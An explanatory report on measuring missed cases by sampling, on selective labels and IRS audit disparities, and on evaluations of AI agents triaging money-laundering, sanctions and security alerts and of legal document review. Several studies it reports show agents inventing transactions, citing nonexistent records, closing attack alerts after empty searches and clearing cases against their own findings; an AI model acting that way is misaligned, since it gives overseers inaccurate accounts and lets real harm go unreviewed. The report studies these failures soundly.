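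Tax authorities can audit people at random, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does in its National Research Program. Examiners in the program check nearly every line of the return, and between 2010 and 2014 they covered roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year. The IRS draws the sample from all returns, including those its risk scores would have selected. But because it audits only about one return in 190, nearly all the sampled returns would otherwise have gone unaudited.

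### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share p of the set-aside cases is problematic. The chance that n randomly chosen cases are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than once in 20 attempts. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes a clean sample of 299 cases, and ruling out one above 0.5% takes 598.

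In the example of a million transactions, the filter set aside 979,120, of which 100 were suspicious. If the bank reads 3,000 of the set-aside transactions and finds nothing suspicious, the upper bound on the suspicious share is 0.1%, or about 979 missed cases. The filter flagged 900 suspicious transactions, so its recall could be anywhere from 900 / (900 + 979), or 48%, to 100%. The true figure is 90%. The bank would get this uninformative result about 74% of the time with a sample of this size.

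Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample with no relevant documents gives a misleading impression of perfect recall. A low elusion rate can give a similarly misleading impression, since even a filter that flagged none of the million transactions would have a rate of only 0.1%.

In a legal review of a million documents, 10% of them relevant, a filter with the same error rates would flag 90,000 relevant documents and set aside 892,000 documents, including 10,000 relevant ones. A sample of 3,000 set-aside documents would contain about 34 relevant ones. The 95% upper bound would then be about 13,400 missed documents, which puts recall at 87% or more, so the lawyers could make a useful statement about recall after reading as many cases as the bank did.

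Habits from document review therefore work poorly in banking. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. For the bank, two percentage points of the set-aside pile would be almost 20,000 transactions, 20 times as many as all the suspicious ones.

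Choosing cases more cleverly can't remove the problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of cases to read grows with N/m, where N is the size of the set-aside pile and m is the number of missed cases to rule out. If m missed cases are scattered at random through the pile, somebody who reads T cases has at most an mT/N chance of finding one, so T has to be a sizeable fraction of N/m. To rule out 100 or more missed cases, the bank would need a random sample of about 28,900 cases with no missed cases in it. At $40 each, reading them would cost about $1.16 million, more than reviewing all the alerts. Even a method that picks each case based on the previous ones would need to read about 8,800 on average, if it may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction.

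Three further conditions affect what the bank may conclude:

- **The reader has to recognise the problems.** If readers recognise only 90% of suspicious transactions, the bank must divide the bound by 0.9. The 979 becomes about 1,088, and the lowest possible recall drops to 45%.
- **Recall needs a second number.** The 48% assumes that the bank knows how many flagged transactions were truly suspicious. Otherwise it must sample those as well. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A clean sample of 300 set-aside sentences limits the misses to 853, and 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 flagged ones imply at least 4,983 relevant sentences among those flagged. Together these put recall at 85% or more.
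- **A sample can certify a filter only once.** If engineers adjust the filter to catch the problems they found in the sample, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. The old one would make it look better than it is.

In the same worked example, finding one relevant sentence among the 300 raises the limit from 853 to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. If an organisation had promised to miss less than 1% of the collection, one relevant sentence in the sample would be enough to turn a pass into a fail.

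### Sampling more where misses are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of the reading time. The bank divides the set-aside cases into groups, for example by score, and samples more heavily where it expects misses. It then weights each group's result by the group's size.

Suppose 60 of the 100 missed transactions are among the 5,000 that scored just below the cut-off. The bank reads 1,000 of these and 2,000 of the remaining 974,120. It can expect to find about 12 suspicious transactions in the first group, whereas a simple sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none. Finding 12 would suggest that about 1.2% of the first group is suspicious, slightly above the 1.1% at which a review pays for itself, so the bank should lower the cut-off to include that group.

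The remedy is only partial. Even if the bank finds no missed cases in a sample of 2,000 from the other, larger group, that group could still contain about 1,460. This is more than the 979 from the simple sample, because a third of the bank's reading now goes elsewhere. The bank can lower the figure by assuming that low-scoring transactions are safer, but the test was supposed to check that assumption. A new laundering method that the model scores as ordinary would be in the larger group, where the bank is least likely to find it.

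### Selective labels and feedback loops

Unread cases also affect the next version of the filter, because a model learns from cases that earlier models or people chose, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a bank's old rules flagged mainly foreign transfers. Nearly all the launderers it confirmed would have used foreign transfers, and a classifier trained on them would score such transfers highly. Analysts would investigate those transfers and confirm more launderers of the same kind, and engineers would add these cases to the training data. Launderers who move money only within the country would be missing from the data each time the model was retrained.

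The bank may not see this loop in its own figures. Precision may rise with each round of training because the model gets better at finding the familiar kind of case. It rose when Gronewald and colleagues retrained their journal-entry model. Recall may rise too if the bank measures it only on reviewed cases.

Random selection breaks the feedback loop because a case's chance of review no longer depends on how the model or an investigator rated it. Engineers can use the results to measure how well the filter works and to train the next one. The drawback is that investigators spend time on mostly harmless cases, and in taxation many honest people go through an intensive audit.

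### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Researchers could detect a racial disparity in the IRS's ordinary audit records but could not explain it from those records alone. The agency's random audits helped them do so. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and some 780,000 ordinary audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

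The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the disparity in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. The two results form the range, and even the lower figure is large. The researchers checked their approach by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that listed race.

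Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Selection was largely automated and didn't use race as an input.

The IRS might have audited Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits couldn't settle this because they covered only the returns the IRS had chosen to examine, so Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to estimate underreporting among all claimants. At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants.

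The researchers then tested ways of selecting returns on the randomly audited claimants, for whom they knew the right answers. They ranked the returns in four ways and "audited" the top 1.45%, the share of claimants that the IRS really audited. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no tax authority could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a model trained on the random audits. The table gives audit rates from the method that produces the lower estimate of disparity.

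| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The ranking selected Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants when it targeted overclaimed refundable credits, and at a lower rate when it targeted all underreported tax. Many credits depend on having children, and Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't meet the rules. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

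The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulation can't prove that the choice of objective caused the real disparity, but the evidence is strong. Government documents describe the main selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and simulating that search produces audit rates close to the actual ones.

The objective explains only part of the gap. Even if the IRS knew exactly which credits were overclaimed, the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 in reality. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that prediction errors account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

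Changing the objective would increase the total cost of auditing claimants almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. Claimants with substantial business income would go from 3% to 93% of those audited, and auditing one of them cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the additional underreporting detected would far exceed the additional cost, but with a fixed staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

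In 2023 the IRS announced that it would study whether it could conduct more audits of business income and deductions by mail, which would make the broader objective cheaper. Brownwatch's opinion piece *The IRS Finally Acknowledged that Racial Disparities in Taxpayer Audit Rates* reports that the agency also committed to re-examining what caused the disparity and refining its approach. Only new audit rates by race could show whether the gap has narrowed.

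## AI agents that investigate alerts and draft conclusions

A classifier gives an analyst a score and perhaps the features behind it. The analyst still has to open the customer's file, go through the payments, search for news about the people involved and write up a decision. An investigation agent, a language model with search tools, does much of this work and chooses each search based on what earlier ones returned.

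Some systems use a language model only to explain a classifier's score, as OCBC does in its search for money mules. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to cite only the features behind the score, so it doesn't look anything up or reach its own verdict. An agent can find evidence the classifier didn't have, but it can also overturn a correct score.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a bank's software raises an alert on a small shop that has received eleven transfers from abroad, totaling $48,000, in three weeks. The steps below combine two published designs. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an agent that sorts alerts, and *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts suspicious activity reports.

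The agent starts with the rule that raised the alert and the period it covers. It retrieves the shop's transactions, the bank's information about the owner, similar past cases and the bank's guidance on this pattern. It also searches news reports and sanctions lists. A separate program masks names and other confidential details before any text goes to an outside language model.

The agent then compares two explanations. The shop may have started selling online to foreign customers, in which case the records should show many buyers and payments to suppliers. Or somebody may be using the account to pass on stolen money, in which case large sums should leave soon after they arrive. If nine of the eleven transfers went on to the same new account within a day, the second explanation fits better, and the agent proposes escalating the alert.

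Torres and colleagues make the agent fill in a fixed form with its verdict, its confidence, the evidence for and against, what is missing and what to do next. Each claim must cite a record. A program checks that the cited records exist and that the amounts and dates in the form match them. If either check fails, the program returns the form for correction.

If an investigator confirms the suspicion, the agent drafts the report's narrative, which explains who did what, when, where and how. Another model compares the draft with the source records. The investigator then edits the draft and files the report. In the United States, investigators normally file within 30 days of detecting the activity. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes.

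### How investigators rated the drafts

Naik and colleagues first tried giving the case data directly to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts in simple cases, but in complicated ones they invented transactions and conversations even when instructed to add nothing, and correcting those drafts used up the time saved.

Co-Investigator AI divides the work among specialised agents. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated its drafts from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these averages by five to get 70% and 61%, and described the 61% as time saved. That figure is a rescaled opinion rather than a measurement of time, and the same conversion would turn the lowest possible rating into a 20% saving. The efficiency average of 3.06 is close to the midpoint of the scale, so the investigators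 found the drafts moderately helpful.

### What evidence retrieval adds

Torres and colleagues tested their triage agent on synthetic money-laundering alerts. They compared methods by F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
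| Model of the transaction network | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The language model alone did worse than either trained classifier. Retrieval accounted for most of its improvement, partly because it gave the model information it otherwise lacked, such as similar past cases.

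A counterfactual check changes a fact and runs the model again. If the agent's main reason for escalating the shop is the new account that received the money, removing that account should weaken or reverse the verdict. When Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its verdict and reasons appropriately 76% of the time, compared with 57% for retrieval alone. In the remaining cases, the evidence the agent cited may not have determined its verdict.

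Citations also need checking, both for whether the cited record exists and for whether it supports the sentence. Without retrieval, 38% of the records that the model cited did not exist. The full system reduced this share to 2%, but 12% of its sentences still contained details that the cited records did not support.

### An agent that did worse than its classifier

A bank that already has a classifier needs to know whether an agent improves on it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on PaySim, a synthetic set of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent.

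Sharma first had to remove a shortcut for detecting fraud that the simulator had created. In 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, the sender's balance changed by the amount sent, to within one currency unit. This was true of only 21.3% of legitimate ones. A classifier with access to the sender's balances scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of ranking quality. Deleting the feature that compared the balance change with the amount sent was not enough, because the decision trees could reconstruct it from the balances. Sharma removed the balances as well, and the score fell to 0.768.

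The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and the most similar known examples of fraud and legitimate activity. Sharma gave it 60 cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. The agent was right in 39 cases, or 65%. Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43 cases, or 71.7%.

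The agent and the classifier disagreed on eight cases, and the classifier was right about six. In all eight, the agent changed "fraud" to "not fraud" and argued coherently that the case was closer to a legitimate example than to a fraudulent one. One case was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 involving an account that had received money from nine senders. The agent described the classifier's score of 0.677 as the strongest evidence, but cleared the transaction because it resembled a legitimate one. The agent could have escalated cases to a person but never did.

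This is good evidence that a coherent rationale does not make a verdict correct, but weaker evidence that the agent would do worse than the classifier in practice. The agent wrongly cleared 6 of 30 frauds and correctly cleared 2 of 30 legitimate transactions that the classifier had flagged. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur about 29% of the time. Half the sample was also fraudulent, compared with only about 0.2% of cases with intermediate scores in the full test data. At that rate, an agent that made the same proportion of errors would clear roughly 190 legitimate transactions for every fraud it let through. Accuracy would rise, but the agent would still miss a fifth of the frauds.

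Sharma also points out that every tool drew on the same data as the classifier, so the agent had no independent evidence. An agent that can search external records might do better.

### Open models on sanctions alerts

Banks compare their customers' names with lists of sanctioned people. Most matches are false, and a first-level analyst closes those that clearly concern somebody else. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether language models could do this. Huyut preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before running the models on the study data.

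The test used 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 represented real people on the UK and EU lists, with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them. The written policy allowed a model to close an alert only if the date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was truly different. Spelling variants and small date errors, such as a swapped day and month, were not grounds for closing an alert.

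The test gave three current open-weight models the policy and both records for each alert. The models are of moderate size, and a bank can run them on its own computers. They did not search for anything themselves, so this tests an agent's judgement but not its ability to gather evidence. For comparison, a simple rule closed alerts with conflicting dates and escalated the rest.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Listed persons missed | Missed after correction |
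|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models saved work mainly on customers who shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar but different surname. The rule could not distinguish such names, so it escalated all these customers.

A model passed the preregistered safety test if its miss rate was less than two percentage points above the rule's, after allowing for chance. All three models passed, but only because of a data error. Huyut had meant to give no listed person a conflicting date, so the rule should have missed nobody. Huyut traced its misses to 21 faulty records. The program that added small date errors had sometimes changed a day near the end of the month to the 18th, which is a real conflict under the policy. The rule correctly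 closed these alerts, but the scoring counted them as misses. Without the faulty records, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed.

The rule exposed an error that would have been hard to notice from the models' results alone, because the results barely changed. Huyut found the error only after the main analysis and did not rerun the models on corrected records.

Each model's main mistake was different. DeepSeek wrongly treated small date errors as conflicts in 18 of its 21 misses. Gemma mistook variants of the same name for different names in 11 of its 17 misses. Qwen closed the alert even though its own stated findings warranted escalation in 17 of its 24 misses.

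The name-matching software caused more misses than any of the models. It raised no alert for 6.9% of listed persons overall, and for 31% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. Huyut suggests using a rule for dates and a model only for names, but has not tested this combination.

### Why security agents closed alerts about real attacks

Computer-security analysts also have to close or escalate alerts, and the most detailed evidence on how agents fail comes from their field. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. The paper tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, in five common agent designs with the same search tools. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed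 70.2%. The best design was also the simplest and cheapest, making up to three searches before giving a verdict.

The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close an alert. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or period. In the shop example, finding no news about the owner would be weak evidence that the owner is honest.

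Asking the agent to review its own decision led to more wrong decisions. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert, even though nobody might look at a closed alert again. In four of the five designs, the agent ran fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one.

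Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or its search was complete enough. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

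The drop in misses probably comes from how the first agent gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat an empty search as a gap, rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, this agent working alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full system. The other two agents reduced false alarms.

The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of activity. Both facts may have made the result better than it would be elsewhere. On another recording from the same collection, of a different attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. Its performance also depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 9% of attacks in the 300-alert subset, while Qwen3.5 9B, a model of similar size, matched GPT-4.1.

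### A current model tracing real stolen funds

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a much newer and stronger model, on 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025. The agent started from a few known transfers, followed the money through transaction records and submitted a list of the transfers it considered relevant. Across the cases, precision averaged 80.8% and recall 59.7%.

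Each of the three largest cases had more than 48,000 relevant transfers. The agent stopped after retrieving less than 2.5% of them and included less than 2% in its answer. In a smaller case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but included only one in its answer. An investigator could use most of the agent's lists as leads but should not assume they are complete.

Finding every transfer is a different task from deciding whether to close an alert, so these figures don't measure how much newer models have improved at triage. Some omissions were also harmless. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had retrieved, but 192 of them had a value of zero.

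### What banks and regulators have published

Banks have started using agents on live alerts, but their published results mostly concern time saved. FNBO, an Omaha bank, says agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Its supplier, Verafin, also claims a 50% reduction for sanctions alerts and for extra checks on customers. The bank's compliance officer said gathering information by hand had given investigators inconsistent starting points.

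Time savings don't show how many cases an agent missed, and high agreement with investigators shows little about it. RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* describes a trial in which a vendor's agents cut manual effort by 90% and false positives by 99%, and agreed with investigators in over 98% of decisions. When true matches are rare, software that closed every alert would also agree with investigators almost every time. To show that the savings were safe, the vendor would need to report recall, the share of true matches that the agents caught.

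Some figures are for other kinds of systems, or are goals not yet reached. Fintech News Hong Kong reports that a global bank cut false positives by 60% and investigated cases about 50% faster, but the system mainly produces risk scores for analysts. The technology company FIS is developing an agent with Anthropic and aims to cut investigations "from hours to minutes", according to CFOtech US. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are helping to develop it, and an investigator reviews each case. A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI* reported that wider availability was planned for the second half of 2026.

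Other banks have announced deployments. Bank of Singapore uses an agent to write reports on the sources of clients' wealth, according to Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*. The chief executive of Pinnacle Financial Partners told investors the bank had already deployed AI for anti-money-laundering work, S&P Global (2026) reported. OCBC has published more detailed live results, but they are for a classifier with written explanations, not an agent. OCBC's analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to review.

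Regulators are encouraging adoption while working out safeguards. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2026), has published material on supporting the use of AI against financial crime. Singapore's financial regulator announced on 3 July 2026 that it would work with the industry to develop safeguards for AI agents, according to AML Intelligence. From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when automated systems decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Huyut notes that this could affect sanctions screening if closing an alert counts as such a decision.

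### Which outputs a person must read

Banks usually have a person read the cases an AI agent escalates, because these can lead to a report or a frozen account. People may never see a case that the agent wrongly closes, so Huyut argues that they should draw their review sample from the closed cases.

Reading every closure would use up most of the time saved. A random sample takes less time and works like an elusion test, but it may contain very few errors. AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts, including seven from the attack, and a random sample of 100 would have about an even chance of missing all seven.

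Disagreements between two methods can show reviewers where to look for errors. After the correction in the sanctions test, the date rule escalated every listed person who had an alert, so every listed person Gemma missed was someone whose alert Gemma closed and the rule escalated. A reviewer who read all such disagreements would have found the 17 missed people among a little over 300 customers, or about one in 18, compared with about one in 98 among all the customers whose alerts Gemma closed. But the reviewer would have had to do almost all the work that Gemma had saved compared with the rule.

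Reviewing only the cases where the agent and the classifier disagree misses the errors they share. In the PaySim test, a perfect reviewer who read all eight disagreements would have raised the number of correct decisions to 45 of 60, two more than the classifier alone. Both the agent and the classifier got the other 15 wrong. Sharma proposed a narrower rule that sent only two cases to a person. Even with both corrected, the total would have been 41, fewer than the classifier's 43. Sharma also designed that rule after inspecting the same 60 cases.

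Software can catch some wrong closures before a person reads them. A program that compared Qwen's findings with its verdicts could have flagged 17 of the model's 24 misses with very little effort. A reviewer who read only the reasons might have approved those 17 closures, because the analysis was correct and only the decision was wrong. To catch errors that neither a program nor a second method flags, the bank still needs a reviewer to check a random sample of closures, using the underlying records as well as the agent's account of them.

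## Machine and human review of legal documents and invoices

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how well people and machines share the work of legal document review. Lawyers call a document responsive if it fits the other side's request.

### How lawyers and software divide the work

A lawyer who knows the case first defines what counts as responsive. In the older kind of technology-assisted review, people label some documents as examples, and a classifier ranks the rest. Under continuous active learning, the classifier keeps retraining on the reviewers' latest decisions and moves the unread documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. Reviewers can stop when responsive documents become rare. With a generative tool, a lawyer writes instructions instead of labelling examples, and a language model labels every document and cites the passages behind each decision.

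First-level reviewers, often junior lawyers on contract, then read the documents the software selected and decide whether each is responsive. A senior lawyer settles any disagreements. In US federal courts, a lawyer must certify that the response came after a "reasonable inquiry".

Reviewers also have to find privileged documents before the other side receives them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), machine help is now common for judging responsiveness but has worked less well for privilege, so many lawyers still check for privilege document by document.

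### Two early studies

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied keyword searches in a corporate lawsuit with about 40,000 documents. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals searched until the lawyer who made the request confirmed in writing that they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the unretrieved documents and had the lawyers judge them without telling them where the documents came from. For the 40 requests they measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This was an upper estimate, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents.

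The lawyers had no reason to suspect a problem, because 79% of the documents they received were relevant. The missing documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. People who were critical of an accident called it an "accident", while those who might be to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Adding search terms to shorten the list of results reduced recall. If a query requires five terms, and each has a 70% chance of occurring to the searcher and a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, the query will find about 3% of the relevant documents (0.7¹⁰).

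Twenty-six years later, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) challenged the belief that lawyers get the best result by reading everything. It used data from a US government evaluation in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Across five requests, two teams using technology achieved an average recall of 76.7% and precision of 84.7%. Law students and professional reviewers had read samples of the same collection. Grossman and Cormack estimated that these readers would have achieved an average recall of 59.3% and precision of 31.7% if they had read all of it.

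The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the average difference in recall was not statistically significant. Technology had much better recall than the reviewers for two requests and about the same for the other three. Its clearest advantage was that it took less effort, since the teams using it read only 1.9% of the collection on average.

The results show what good teams could achieve with technology, and a typical team may do worse. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven participating teams that they expected to do best, and Cormack had worked on one of the two. People on that team read every document before including it in their results, so the study compared two ways of using human readers.

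Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these to be plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email about "shredding" when the request concerned destroying documents. They attributed another 31% to misreading the request and considered only 4% debatable.

### The Redgrave case study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of a generative tool with an established process that combines active learning and human reviewers. Both used Relativity software. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes the test, which used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

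An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's output and marked 73 as responsive. The table compares both processes with the expert's decisions, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Generative tool | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
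| Responsive documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents selected, of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Lawyers' and reviewers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Keeling concluded that the generative tool was faster and found more. Redgrave then gave its data to the two researchers behind the Enron study. Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the two recall figures are not comparable, because only one process included a human filter, the people involved had different ideas of what was responsive, and the processes balanced recall and precision differently.

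### What the human filter did to recall

Under the established process, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a first-level reviewer agreed that it was responsive. The generative tool's selections counted without that review. Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the two systems with and without it.

| | Recall, generative tool | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
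| Software's selection alone | 88% | 97.2% |
| After the first-level reviewers' decisions | 59.5% | 64% |

In the expert's sample, the reviewers' filtering lowered recall from 97% to 64%. Active learning selected 71 of the 73 responsive documents, but the reviewers rejected 24 of those, leaving 47.

The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so even perfect software could not have raised recall above 66% with these reviewers. The generative tool found 64 of the 73 responsive documents. If the reviewers had rejected a third of those, about 42 would have remained, which is close to the 43 or 44 documents implied by the measured recall of 59.5%.

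The filter also removed many unresponsive documents. Active learning had sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, of which only about 9% were responsive by the expert's standard. After review, roughly 5,400 remained, of which 39% were responsive.

For the same reason, the 97.2% is weak evidence that active learning is the better system. Selecting three-quarters of the documents at random would have given a recall of about 76%. The generative tool selected only about 10,100 documents, or 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning without the filter would probably cost too much.

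Cormack and Grossman ran a fairer test, without the filter, using a third method. They trained it on just 2,000 of the first-level reviewers' decisions, and it roughly matched the generative tool at both of its cut-offs. This suggests that older machine learning can do about as well as the generative tool on this task, although Cormack and Grossman developed the third method themselves.

The time saving is also smaller when the processes do the same job. If the 1,123 hours covered the 34,409 documents, the reviewers read about 31 documents an hour. At that pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, compared with 18 hours of a lawyer's time for the generative tool. Having reviewers read the generative tool's 10,100 selections would add about 330 hours, which is still less than a third of the time the established process needed.

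Without the filter, lawyers would also hand over documents that nobody had checked for responsiveness, and about seven in ten of them would be unresponsive. In January, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. If lawyers still read every selected document for privilege, the tool's low precision also gives them more to read.

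### Different standards and cut-offs

A high score in the Redgrave study may mean only that someone interpreted the request as the expert did. The lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions may have been closer to the expert's view than the first-level reviewers were. If so, better instructions for the reviewers might have narrowed the gap between their scores and the tool's without changing the software.

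The processes also had different cut-offs. The generative tool sorted documents into categories, and it reached its recall of almost 88% only when documents labelled "marginal", and even those labelled "error", were counted as responsive. A stricter cut-off included only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents. Cormack and Grossman object that the tool offered no principled way to choose between these cut-offs, whereas a ranked list lets lawyers stop when further reading no longer seems worthwhile.

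Keeling attributes the tool's low precision partly to the small share of responsive documents, about 7%. Cormack and Grossman reply that the teams in the Enron evaluation achieved high precision even though 1.5% or less of the documents were relevant. However, people had checked every document one of those teams submitted, so Cormack and Grossman are also comparing a filtered result with an unfiltered one.

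The reanalysis is good evidence against the claim that generative AI found far more because it was the better technology. It doesn't show that the two technologies are equally good in general, because the study covered one case, one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation is also famous, so a language model might do worse on a dispute that nobody has written about.

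### A quality check that reported 100% recall

The established process's own quality check sampled the set-aside documents and estimated recall at 100%. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron contrasts this with the 64% recall measured by the expert's random sample of the whole collection. The check could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and rejected. Those mistaken rejections also went back into the training data, so the software learned to classify similar documents as unresponsive.

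An elusion test that leaves out the documents that reviewers rejected can therefore give a very good result for a process that misses a third of the responsive documents. Adding the rejected documents to the sample would reveal these errors, but ACEDS warns that checkers may be biased if they know that every document in the sample was originally judged unresponsive. Mixing in documents that reviewers accepted would hide which ones they had rejected.

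### Language models and lawyers on invoices

Companies also have to check the invoices that outside law firms send them. A company's billing rules may forbid charging for clerical work or combining several unrelated tasks in one entry. A reviewer compares each line with the rules and decides whether to dispute the charge.

*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, lawyers and billing staff on 50 invoices with 492 line items. A panel of nine experienced invoice reviewers provided the correct answers. The table includes the models with the highest and lowest line-item scores.

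| Reviewer | Correct decisions on whole invoices | F-score on line items | Seconds per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 81% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 63% | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 52% | 6 |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% | 195 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 40% | 258 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% | 317 |

The F-score is the F1 measure used for the money-laundering agents. It combines precision and recall into one number that is closer to the lower of the two, so a reviewer can't get a high score by disputing everything or only the most obvious violations.

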